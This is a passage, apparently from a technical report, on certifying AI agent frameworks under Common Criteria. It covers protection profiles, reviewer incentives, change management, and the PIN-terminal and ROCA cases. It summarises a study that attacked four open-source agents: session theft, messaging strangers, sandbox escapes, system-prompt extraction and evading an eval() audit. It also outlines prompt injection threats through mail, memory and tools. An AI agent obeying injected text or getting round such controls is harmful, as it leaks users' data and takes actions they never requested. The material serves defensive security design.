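Still, the results mildly favor the standard. Of the nine requirements the team examined, seven were associated with slightly fewer vulnerabilities and six with clearly less severe ones, and none was significantly associated with more vulnerabilities or more severe ones. EUCLEAK fits this pattern, although the correlations don't include it. The flaw went undetected in the strictest evaluations available, but exploiting it requires physical access, expensive equipment and rare skills. Swissbit, which makes another login key with the same library, rated it 4.9 on the usual ten-point severity scale in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024).

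## Choosing a shared profile and an outside reviewer

Once the maker of the mail assistant has listed the threats, written the justifications and collected test results, it still has to choose whose threat list to use and who should check the argument. It can write its own security target or claim conformance to a protection profile that others wrote for that class of products.

### Who picks the threats

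A maker that writes its own target can start at once and describe the product exactly, including oddities such as the calendar tool's free text. But the maker then also picks the threats that evaluators will judge the product against. A maker with no good defense against third-party tools will be tempted to leave out T3, or to assume that toolmakers are honest. A buyer comparing two such targets has to compare their threat lists and assumptions first.

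With a shared profile, the profile's sponsor makes this choice instead of the individual maker. According to Common Criteria, typical sponsors are technical communities seeking consensus, developers who want a minimum baseline for their kind of product, and large buyers such as governments. These sponsors have different interests. A group of agent makers could agree to list only threats that all their products already handle, which would make the products comparable but no safer. Large buyers have more reason to list the threats that worry them, although NSA's profile for Windows 2000 listed none.

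A profile should make each evaluation cheaper, because makers can reuse its threats, objectives and reasoning. But profiles take time to write, and they go out of date. The program of ICCC (2026), the International Common Criteria Conference, included a talk on updating the shared database profile, subtitled "Because 2020 Was a While Ago." Attacks on agents change much faster than attacks on databases. The organizers also advertised a workshop by calling certification the place "where good products go to slow down," and listed changing profiles among the difficulties. They had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted people to attend, but their audience knew the process well.

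### Exact conformance

The author of a profile decides how closely a security target has to follow it:

| Type | What the maker may do |
|---|---|
| Demonstrable | State the threats and requirements differently, if the result is equivalent or stricter |
| Strict | Add threats and requirements, but leave none out |
| Exact | Use the profile's threats, objectives and requirements and add no others |

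None of the three allows partial conformance. Under strict conformance, the product must do at least what the profile requires, and the maker may not add an assumption that something else will do part of the product's job. For example, if the profile requires an agent framework to check recipients, the maker can't assume that the mail server will do it.

Under exact conformance, the maker must claim everything the profile requires and nothing more. This rule is meant to keep out claims that the profile's writers have not considered. The writers can still make some requirements optional, or make them depend on a choice the maker states elsewhere in the target. A maker can also claim two exact profiles together, but only if each profile lists the other as one it can be combined with.

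This makes products easy to compare, since two conforming targets differ only in the optional requirements and in how the makers filled in the blanks. The drawback is that the certificate doesn't recognize better defenses. If a profile for agents didn't mention memory, the mail assistant could still block writing to memory after reading outside text (M8), but its certificate would not cover that rule. A buyer couldn't tell from the certificate whether the assistant had this protection or stored anything a stranger wrote.

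For agents, strict conformance is probably the better choice for now, because makers are still discovering threats and need to add them. Exact conformance will make more sense once the list of threats has settled. Until then, a maker who has to use an exact profile can publish the additional threats and their justifications in a separate coverage argument.

### What a profile for agent frameworks would contain

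The profile would apply to frameworks that give a language model tools and let it read text from people other than the user. It would treat the model as untrusted. The six threats to the mail assistant are a reasonable start, but some of them matter only to products with a particular feature:

| Applies to | Threats |
|---|---|
| Every framework | Private content reaches someone the user did not approve; outside text causes an unrequested action; a tool process reads stored credentials; the model exceeds its instructions |
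| Frameworks with memory | Injected text acts in a later session |
| Frameworks that accept third-party tools | A tool's description or results misdirect the agent |
| Frameworks that serve several people | One person reads or changes another's session |

The last threat is new, because the mail assistant has only one user. The requirements for each feature should be compulsory for any product that has it. If they were optional, a maker could include the memory in its product but leave the threat out of its threat model.

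In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, suggests another way to find threats. Designers should start with the worst thing an agent could do under any failure, then remove the routes that lead to it. This would suit a profile well because the worst outcomes change less often than the attacks.

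The standard's catalogue already has requirements for access control, information flow, authentication and audit records, which can express the recipient rule, the isolation of credentials and the log. It seems to lack at least three things. The first is a rule for text that has passed through a model. The information-flow requirements work with labels on data, but a model mixes everything it reads, so the new rule would have to give the model's output the least trusted label of any of its inputs. The second is a requirement that ties a user's approval to one exact action. The third is a good way to express a defense that works most of the time, such as a filter.

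The memory rule shows how an author could write a new requirement:

> After a session has read content from [assignment: untrusted sources], the framework shall refuse to write to memory until the session ends.

An "assignment" is a blank for the maker to fill in. If the profile leaves it completely open, a maker could write "email" and ignore tool results, the gap that splitting T4 revealed. The profile should therefore include a minimum list and let makers add to it.

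In project 26160, ISO and IEC are considering a class of functional requirements for AI, along with notes on how evaluators should apply the existing assurance requirements.

### Profiles and standards in progress

The closest published proposal is a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. Ilyes Azouani of CLR Labs, a French laboratory, was scheduled to present it at the conference on 1 October 2026. The abstract, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), proposes that evaluators use ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing on AI-specific assets, instead of concentrating on attacks against the model. This suits agents, because a theft like T1 ends in an ordinary call to a mail server. But a profile for every kind of machine learning probably can't cover calendar invitations or confirmation screens in detail, so agents would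 need their own module.

In another talk that morning, Seth Nielson, who runs the security company Crimson Vista, started from the problem that evaluators expect the same input to produce the same output, which a language model doesn't guarantee. The abstract, ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), says that in the long term, profiles could include add-on packages that set limits for probabilistic outputs. For now, a maker could seek an EAL2 certificate by keeping the model outside the product's security functions, behind "mediator" components that behave predictably.

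The mail assistant already has this structure, with the outbound gate and the confirmation code as mediators. But EAL2 includes only AVA_VAN.2, which is too low a grade for a maker worried about an expert working for a hostile toolmaker.

Evaluators also have no agreed way to score attacks on agents. The planned points table for deep learning mainly covers image recognition, although ISO/IEC (2025) allow its use in other fields. According to the abstract of ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk about the table was to cover language models and agents.

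The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are further along with a draft standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), though it isn't a protection profile. It is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, and makers of other systems can use it too. Much of its outline resembles a coverage argument, with clauses on linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures to one another, on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. A provider who can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another measure but has to justify it in the technical documentation.

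The draft has two limits when applied to agents. First, it covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards, so a maker who followed it alone could overlook T5, in which a tool process reads stored credentials. Second, it defines indirect prompt injection, which hides in documents and mail, but its clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long. Data poisoning gets five subclauses, on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. The text may still change. The public comment period in Germany ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026).

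In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. FDD, a think tank, complained in March 2026 that both agent versions were still in development while federal agencies were already deploying agents. It also pointed out that NIST's guidance on secure development for generative AI covers the model but not how agents are deployed or operated.

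The other project began with a preliminary draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NIST (2026) scheduled a working session in May on extending it to agents. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The profile helps an organization set priorities for its own security. It is not a protection profile, and a laboratory couldn't test a product against it.

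### Whether any agent has a certificate

No AI agent appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate that covers what the agent does. In October 2026, experts were still proposing ways to certify products that contain language models, and France's cybersecurity agency had its own proposal on the same program.

Advertising may give buyers the wrong impression of what a certificate covers. In March 2025, the Swedish firewall maker Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for its "AI-powered" software, cOS Core 15. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target, so the certificate, though genuine, gave no assurance about them. Anyone who sees a certificate for an agent product should therefore check whether the security target includes the code that runs the model's tool calls.

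### Four open-source agents compared

Without certificates, buyers depend on what makers publish and on independent tests. The most useful comparison so far is the May 2026 study by Pirch and colleagues, who attacked four open-source agents. OpenClaw is the original, built for broad functionality. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, and Nanobot is a deliberately small one, with a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its connections.

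The attackers in the study can send an agent messages or supply something it uses, such as a skill, a file or a website. They know the source code and default settings but have no direct access to the host. The team assumed that the model would do whatever an attacker wanted and that the procedure for admitting a new contact was secure. The team excluded attacks on the agents' web management pages.

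Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the team reset before every test. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what the agent did to files and network connections, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three trials. There were 16 attacks in five groups:

| Defense under attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
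|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to tools and code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents, and the team found no protection against either. In one, an attacker copied another user's session. In the other, the agent sent messages to people it should not have contacted. Sandboxes were much more effective, although small mistakes still let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions to its model.

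The totals are a poor basis for ranking the products. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features involved, and one didn't apply to Nanobot. Of the attacks that did apply, 7 of 12 succeeded against IronClaw and 7 of 15 against Nanobot. The totals also count stealing a whole session the same as obtaining a list of account names. A buyer who is the agent's only user may not care about either.

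The comparison in the sandbox row is uneven because the team switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as the project's documentation recommends, but tested OpenClaw with its sandbox off. Nanobot's zero therefore applies to a carefully configured Linux installation, and a customer who accepts the defaults shouldn't expect the same result.

Most of the tests used one open model, Qwen3.5. The team repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most attacks still worked, some after rewording. With GPT-5.5, the team could not steal another user's session within its budget. A better model can make an attack harder, but it doesn't add the missing barrier between users.

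The study also checks what makers publish. OpenClaw's documentation includes a formal threat model, not just a list of mitigations, yet the team found "blatant gaps" between its security roadmap and the code. For example, OpenClaw's audit looks for `eval(...)`, a command that runs text as a program, but finds it only when the parentheses are on the same line. An attacker can evade the audit by writing the command another way. Reading the threat model would not have revealed this failure of correctness.

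### Reviewing one row of a feature table

Pirch and colleagues also rated the four agents on nine protection mechanisms borrowed from operating systems. Makers publish similar tables of features, and a reader can test any row by rebuilding the chain from threat to test. Network filtering is a good example, because NemoClaw was the only one of the four agents to apply it broadly:

| Item | NemoClaw's network filtering |
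|---|---|
| Threat | Someone who can message the agent makes it write to a third person |
| Property | The agent writes only to people the user has approved |
| Mitigation | A gateway blocks unauthorized connections |
| Setting | On in the tested configuration |
| Test | The agent could not fetch an arbitrary web page, but it did message an arbitrary person |

The filter works, but it doesn't achieve the property, probably because NemoClaw used Telegram in these tests, and a message to a stranger goes to the same Telegram servers as a message to the user. A filter that checks only the server can't tell the two messages apart. The row would support a narrower property, "the agent connects only to approved servers." To achieve the broader one, the maker would also have to check the recipient's account, as the mail assistant's gate checks each address.

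A table that maps features to OWASP's list for agentic applications needs the same treatment. One principle in the list is "least agency", which means an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires. A maker could write "permission system" beside it and call the item covered. IronClaw's permission system has four coarse permissions for sandboxed tools, one of which concerns calling other tools. If a single permission covers every tool, the user can't let an agent read the calendar without also letting it send mail. The reviewer should ask which property the feature is supposed to guarantee, then look for an action that violates that property while the feature works as documented.

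### The British PIN terminals

An outside reviewer can find such gaps, but not every reviewer has a reason to look hard. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University described attacks on two PIN terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

When a customer typed a PIN, the terminal sent it to the card's chip for checking. With many British cards, the PIN traveled unencrypted. The manufacturers had fitted tamper sensors but left the data line between the card and the terminal's processor within reach. On the Ingenico terminal, the researchers tapped the line with a bent paper clip inserted through a compartment at the back. On the Dione, they drilled a small hole and used a needle. A hidden recorder could then collect card details and PINs, and a criminal could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card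 to use in machines that didn't check the chip.

The terminals' individual protections mostly worked as intended. The terminals failed because nobody had made sure that these protections together covered the PIN along its whole route. This was a failure of sufficiency, like the mail assistant's unguarded calendar tool.

The British banks' trade association, APACS, described terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", a term easily confused with "certified". "Evaluated" meant that a laboratory had examined a terminal. For certification, the government's certification body, then part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would also have had to check the laboratory's work and issue a certificate. Certification normally produces a public report as well. Here the evaluation reports were confidential, and neither the researchers nor the shops and cardholders who relied on the terminals could read them.

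The researchers blamed the incentives as well as the engineering. A manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory known for failing products may lose business to a more lenient one. When a terminal is weak, other people bear the loss. A bank could cite the evaluation against a customer who disputed a withdrawal.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the banking industry's standards to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department. A defense ministry that orders a careless evaluation risks its own secrets, but a payment terminal manufacturer that does so mainly risks other people's money.

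Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge, would not work on a large scale and ignored the industry's fraud monitoring. These are reasonable points about attack potential and the rest of the payment system. But a company that relies on them should publish the score it gave the attack and explain how the monitoring would stop it, so that others can check. Certifiers can also argue, as Slegers did about the Taiwanese identity cards, that a certificate applies only under its stated conditions. Slegers, who now chairs the Common Criteria conference and heads the certification company TrustCB, is right about certificates with public documents, but the argument doesn't help a cardholder who isn't allowed to see the report.

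### Choosing a reviewer for an agent

The maker of an agent will usually have to pay for the review, but it can reduce the conflict of interest this creates. The simplest step is to promise, before the work begins, to publish the full report whatever the result. The report should include the threat list, what was excluded from the review, the time the testers spent and the attacks that succeeded. If the maker commissions several reviews, it should disclose all of them, since otherwise it could publish only the most favorable one.

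The reviewer should not also write the argument; SAIC did both for Windows 2000. A fixed fee with a bonus for each serious flaw gives testers a reason to keep looking, and a standing reward for outside researchers brings in people the maker did not choose. Eighty evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw, which suggests that outside researchers are worth paying even when a good laboratory has already approved the product.

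Large customers can also choose the laboratory themselves, perhaps sharing the cost with others who use the same framework. A small office can't do that, but it can bring its own list of threats to the negotiation instead of accepting the maker's. Traficom provides a threat-modeling template and procurement guidance for this purpose. Whenever the word "evaluated" appears in an offer, the office can also ask who did the evaluation, against which threats, and where the report is.

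## Keeping the argument valid when the agent changes

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in its evaluated configuration. An agent may change too often for such a certificate to be useful. The maker of the mail assistant may change the model, the standing instructions, a tool or a default permission in any week. A reviewer's report on the March version is then only partial evidence about the version a customer installs in June. The maker can't repeat the whole argument every week, so it needs a way to decide which parts a change affects.

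### How the standard handles a changed product

The standard's rules for changes are in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard. After changing a certified product, the developer performs an impact analysis in five steps:

1. Identify the certified version and the evidence supplied for it.
2. Describe each change to the product and to the way the developer builds it.
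3. Go through the assurance requirements one by one and list the evidence that each change affects.
4. Update that evidence, repeating tests where necessary.
5. Conclude whether the effect on assurance is minor or major.

The certification body then decides for itself whether the changes are minor. If it agrees that they are, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing, usually without new laboratory work. This process, called maintenance, can generally continue for two years after certification. A major change requires a re-evaluation and a new certificate.

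Whether a change is minor or major depends more on its effect on assurance than on its size. New hardware outside the product's boundary is usually a minor change if the interface stays the same, while any change to the functional requirements is major. A bug fix can be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. Japan's certification body, IPA, therefore asks developers who use maintenance repeatedly to check the total change since the original certification. The mail assistant's maker should do the same. If it starts with a cap of 20 addresses on the recipient list and raises the cap by five every month, the cap will be 80 after a year, even though no single increase looks important.

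Two of the standard's examples of minor changes are a poor guide for agents. The first is a change to the source code of a product certified at EAL1, which is minor because the evidence at that level doesn't include source code. By the same logic, an agent maker who had gathered little evidence would seldom have to re-examine anything. The second is a change to the stated threats or assumptions that leaves the requirements the same. But in a coverage argument, someone always has to check whether the existing rules counter a new threat.

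Maintenance also doesn't cover attacks discovered since certification. For those, the certificate holder can request a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. The holder decides whether to publish the result. If the product does worse than before and the holder publishes, the certificate stays valid but the lower grade becomes public. If the holder doesn't publish, the certificate moves to the archive. A re-assessment can't add a threat, because it uses the original security target.

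When a product is built on other certified products, the German and Dutch certification schemes require the oldest certificate in the chain to be reassessed every 18 months. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the Dutch smart-card certificates it checked relied on a certificate more than 18 months old, compared with 23% of the German ones, though some reassessments may be unpublished.

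### What maintenance updates leave out

The published maintenance report describes the changes and lists the affected evidence. Only the developer and the certification body see the full impact analysis, which includes the reasons for calling a change minor.

In their earlier study of certified products, Janovsky and colleagues found and read 25 updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability in the product. One developer had revised the guidance to "ensure a vulnerable feature, which is disabled by default, remains disabled." The feature apparently stayed in the product, so customers were safe only if they followed the guidance. Another developer fixed three vulnerabilities in an update three years after certification, although all three were already public when the product was certified. In several other updates, developers argued that a vulnerability was outside the evaluated part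 of the product and gave their reasons only in the unpublished analysis.

The first two are single cases. Some of the unpublished reasons may be good, but a buyer can't tell. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the impact analyses and listing every vulnerability considered. *Chain of trust* adds that some vendors responded to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the flaw. Narrowing the scope can be reasonable when nobody can update the component.

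An agent maker can easily be more open than this by publishing a short note with each release that lists what changed, which threats it re-examined, what it found, and why it didn't re-examine the others.

### Which changes reopen which threats

The maker should decide in advance which changes reopen the argument, so that nobody has to judge this on the day of a release. For each change, it follows the links in the trace table from the changed part to the threats, retests those rows and rewrites their justifications if necessary. For the mail assistant, the list could look like this:

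| Change | Threats to reopen |
|---|---|
| Model or standing instructions | T1, T2, T6 |
| New tool, or a new ability in an old one | Every threat involving an asset, action or outgoing route that it adds |
| Mail filter | T1, T2, T4 |
| Confirmation screen, or the actions that need confirmation | T1, T2, T4, T6 |
| Sandbox library or its settings | T1, T3, T5 |
| Rule for writing to memory | T4 |
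| Default setting or permission | Every threat linked to the mitigation it controls |
| Newly published attack on a similar mitigation | Every threat linked to that mitigation |

The last entry applies even if the assistant hasn't changed at all.

The original trace table links credential isolation (M5) only to T5, so the maker would have missed that the justifications for T1 and T3 also depend on the sandbox. The repaired justification for T1 relies on tools having no network access of their own, and the one for T3 relies on the connector being a tool's only route to the model. The sandbox enforces both conditions. Whenever the maker rewrites a justification, it should therefore add a link for every part the new text relies on.

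The maker also records the versions to which each piece of evidence applies:

| Evidence | Versions to record |
|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks on the model and filter | Model name returned by the supplier, standing instructions, filter |
| Code review of the outbound gate | Gate code, list of functions that send anything out |
| User study of confirmations | Confirmation screen, typical number of prompts per day |
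| Attacks from inside the sandbox | Sandbox library, access rules, host operating system |

If any of these no longer matches the current release, the evidence is out of date until someone repeats the test or records why the difference doesn't matter.

### Replacing the model

If the maker adopts a new model, T1 and T2 reopen because both are linked to M1, the model's training. T6 also reopens because the model itself is the source of that threat.

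T1 takes the least work, since its repaired justification doesn't depend on M1. The maker reruns the tests of the gate, because the new model may format addresses or combine tool calls in ways the old one never did. If the tests pass, the justification can stay. Until testers have attacked the new model, the maker has to withdraw any published figure for how often the assistant resists injected instructions.

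T2 and T6 depend on users reading confirmations (E1), and a new model can weaken that assumption even if the confirmation code stays the same. If the new model splits a task into eight actions where the old one used three, users will see more prompts and probably read each one less carefully. The maker should count the prompts per task with both models before relying on the old user study. If the number rises sharply, the maker should also recheck T1 and T4, because their justifications partly depend on E1.

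For T6, testers can give both models the same vague requests, such as "free up some time on Friday", and compare what each one tries to do. A more capable model may do worse on this test because it can find a way to finish a task that the old model would have abandoned.

### Adding a payment tool

Suppose the maker then adds its own tool for paying invoices from the user's bank account. Money becomes the sixth asset and paying the fifth kind of action, so the table of combinations grows from 120 to 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, and the maker has 60 new combinations to check.

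T1 must be argued again because a payment usually includes a free-text reference that the payee can read, and an injected instruction could copy a line from the bank's letter into it. The existing justification lists four ways for mail content to leave the assistant, but not this one. The maker could limit the reference to a short invoice number and make the gate check it along with the payee.

The maker must argue T2 again because an email could now cause a payment. The confirmation step already covers every action that changes something, but its screen has to show the exact account and amount. The maker also has to reconsider how much risk it can leave to the user's attention, because a careless click could now empty an account instead of moving a meeting. A daily spending limit in the framework would cap the loss even if the user approves everything.

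Neither threat covers a forged invoice. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber and a stranger's email supplies a different account number, the money could go to a thief while T2's property remains true, because the user did request a payment. The maker should add a threat, T7, with the property "money goes only to an account that the user has approved for that payee." The framework could enforce this by refusing any account number that the user hasn't entered or checked outside the mail.

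### What can run automatically

Software can check most exact rules at every release, but each check leaves some work for a person:

| Automatic check | Work for a person |
|---|---|
| Compare the functions that can send anything out with the last approved list | Argue T1 again for each new function |
| Try unlisted recipients on every outgoing route | Review the gate's code when it changes |
| Try to read other credentials from inside the sandbox | Look for new ways out of a changed sandbox |
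| Try to write to memory after each kind of reading | Decide whether a new source counts as outside text |
| Replay every attack that has succeeded before | Devise new attacks, with software to help |
| Compare default settings and recorded versions with the previous release | Decide whether a difference matters |

A failed check should block the release, and a change that fits no entry on the maker's list should go to a person.

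Software can also keep the links to components current. Abstractions Lab (2026) lists this among the requirements for a set of development tools that includes a Common Criteria toolbox. The tools must import a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components) and link each component to requirements in both directions. When the sandbox library is updated, the tools could then flag T1, T3 and T5 without anyone having to remember the connection. The maker should make sure the list also includes the rented model and any tool servers, since these are not installed with the product.

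### Finding the step that failed

An incident is evidence against some part of the argument, and the maker has to work out which part. Suppose the bank's letter reaches an attacker. The same loss could have four different causes:

| Finding | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The email came from a colleague's hijacked account, but T1 names only strangers | The threat was missing | Add it and check every mitigation against it |
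| The letter left in the web address of an image that the assistant displayed | The justification was wrong | Close the route and look for others |
| The list held 3,000 recipients, including the attacker | An assumption (E2) was false | Enforce a limit in the framework |
| The gate compared display names instead of addresses | A mitigation was faulty | Fix the code and search for the same mistake elsewhere |

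After an incident, investigators can begin by asking whether the threat was on the list. If it was, they check whether each linked mitigation worked as described and whether each assumption held. If they all did, the justification for considering them sufficient together must be wrong. Several parts of the argument can fail in one incident, so investigators should answer all the questions even after finding one cause. They will need a log of the model, settings and software versions in use at the time.

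Sometimes no step has failed. The justification for T1 allows for a user approving a message without noticing a private detail in it. If that happened, the maker should check whether it happens more often than buyers were led to expect.

### ROCA

In January 2017, researchers in the Czech Republic, Britain and Italy discovered a faulty mitigation in a component that many certified products shared. They found it by studying the statistics of RSA keys from smart cards, without seeing any source code. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA* ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"), traced the flaw to an Infineon software library that generated keys.

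Infineon's library chose the two secret primes of each key in a special form, which Švenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, gives as

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed product of small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary from one prime to the next, which leaves far fewer possibilities than a free choice of primes. An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder when *p* is divided by *M*, and can then use Coppersmith's method to recover the rest of *p*.

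The attack needs only the public key. Nemec and colleagues estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key costs $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. The weakness came from the special form of the primes, not from the random-number generator as in Taiwan, so every RSA key from the library had it, although keys of some lengths were still too hard to break. The product of two such primes is a power of 65537 modulo *M*, so a short program can easily check any public key for the weakness.

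Products with the flaw had held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 with additions since at least 2012. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) counted at least a billion affected chips worldwide (*Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, 2018). They were in laptops, login tokens and identity documents, in countries including Slovakia and Brazil. About 800,000 were in Estonian identity cards, which people used to log in and sign documents at nearly 5,000 services.

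The researchers told Infineon in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Estonia could have learned of the problem in June, when an affected Austrian provider's incident report went to all EU member states. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the report identified two versions of a smart-card product, neither of which Estonia used, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA. It named the company that assembled the product but not the chip's maker.

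*ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) analyzed interviews with 41 experts who worked on the Estonian case. The Estonian specialists who read the Austrian notice found it too general to be relevant. Interviewees also said Infineon's representative in Estonia had denied in June that the Austrian problem concerned Estonian cards. Some suspected that Estonia was too small a customer to matter, while others suspected that the company was keeping the flaw quiet until it had a patch. This is the Estonian side's account, and the state was making claims against the card's supplier, Gemalto, at the time.

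The researchers gave the warning that worked when they contacted the Estonian authority on 30 August. The authority told the public on 5 September, in RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), less than two months before the full paper was due. Estonia switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, which they already supported through a separate library, and cardholders could install the change from home. The choice was quick because there were few alternatives, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. Most of the time went into the software for the cards, the update system and the services that had to accept the new keys. In November, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. The government knew of no identity theft that had used the flaw.

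Estonia had also underestimated its dependence on the cards. Earlier in 2017, officials had asked public institutions which services relied on the cards, and only one reported a dependency, a mild one. When officials asked again during the crisis, every institution had some. A maker who wants to know which features depend on a component should therefore look at the code and configuration, not just ask the teams.

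### Tracing a flaw through certificates

Certified products often cite the certificates of their components, so Janovsky and colleagues tested whether these references could have led an investigator from the Austrian notice to the Estonian card. The two products in the notice cite two Infineon chips. More than a hundred certificates cite those chips, but the Estonian card's certificate is not one of them, because the card used a different chip with the same library. An investigator would have needed the expertise to recognize that the library was the common factor and list every chip with version 1.02.013 of it before an automatic search of the references could help.

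The later study shows how far such a flaw can spread. Among 5,394 certified products, a chip with the ROCA library had the most other products relying on it, with 77 citing the chip directly or through another product. In the groups that the team checked by hand, 69% of the references meant that one product used the other as a whole. Even then, it might not use the faulty function. A reference is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable. With ROCA, owners could find out by testing a key.

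Švenda, who helped discover ROCA, sees little change in certification since 2017. Users still don't know what the laboratories tested. Researchers who want samples of a newer Estonian card must sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from publishing their results.

### A flaw in a shared part of an agent

Agent makers also share components, such as a model, a tool server or a framework library. Two assistants may run the same model under different product names, just as two Infineon chips contained the same library. Each maker should therefore record the exact version of every component, including components inside other components, and ask suppliers for the same information.

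A supplier who finds a flaw should name the lowest-level part that is faulty, its versions and the guarantee that no longer holds. If the notice were "Versions 2.1 to 2.4 of the sandbox library let a process contact addresses that are not on its list", the mail assistant's maker could find the component in its records and reopen T1, T3 and T5 the same day. A notice such as "Our assistant has a security weakness" would leave other makers in Estonia's position. The notice should also include a test if possible. Estonia sent other EU countries a detailed technical warning about ROCA, yet Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which also had faulty chips, did not understand it well.

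The problem's urgency depends on what the argument assumed about the part. If someone finds a phrase that makes the shared model obey any instruction, the defense against T5 still holds, because the maker never trusted the model. The defenses against T2 and T6 then depend even more on users reading confirmations, and the maker may want to suspend risky actions. A compromised room-booking server is less urgent, because the connector limits the harm it can do. A flaw in the sandbox is worse, because three justifications rely on the sandbox.

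Legal reporting duties may not produce a warning in time. The Estonian authority concluded that the official channels were designed for incidents that had already caused harm. The EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act requires reporting of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*). That duty would probably not have applied to ROCA, since nobody knew of any attacks. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) points out that telling the vendor is separate from telling the people who run affected systems. A maker should therefore keep a current security contact for every supplier and every customer.

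The maker should also prepare a fallback. Estonia would have suffered much more if its cards had contained only one cryptographic library. The mail assistant could have a read-only mode that still summarizes mail but can't send messages, make payments or change anything. The maker has to make the argument for that mode and test it in advance, because there will be no time after a warning arrives.
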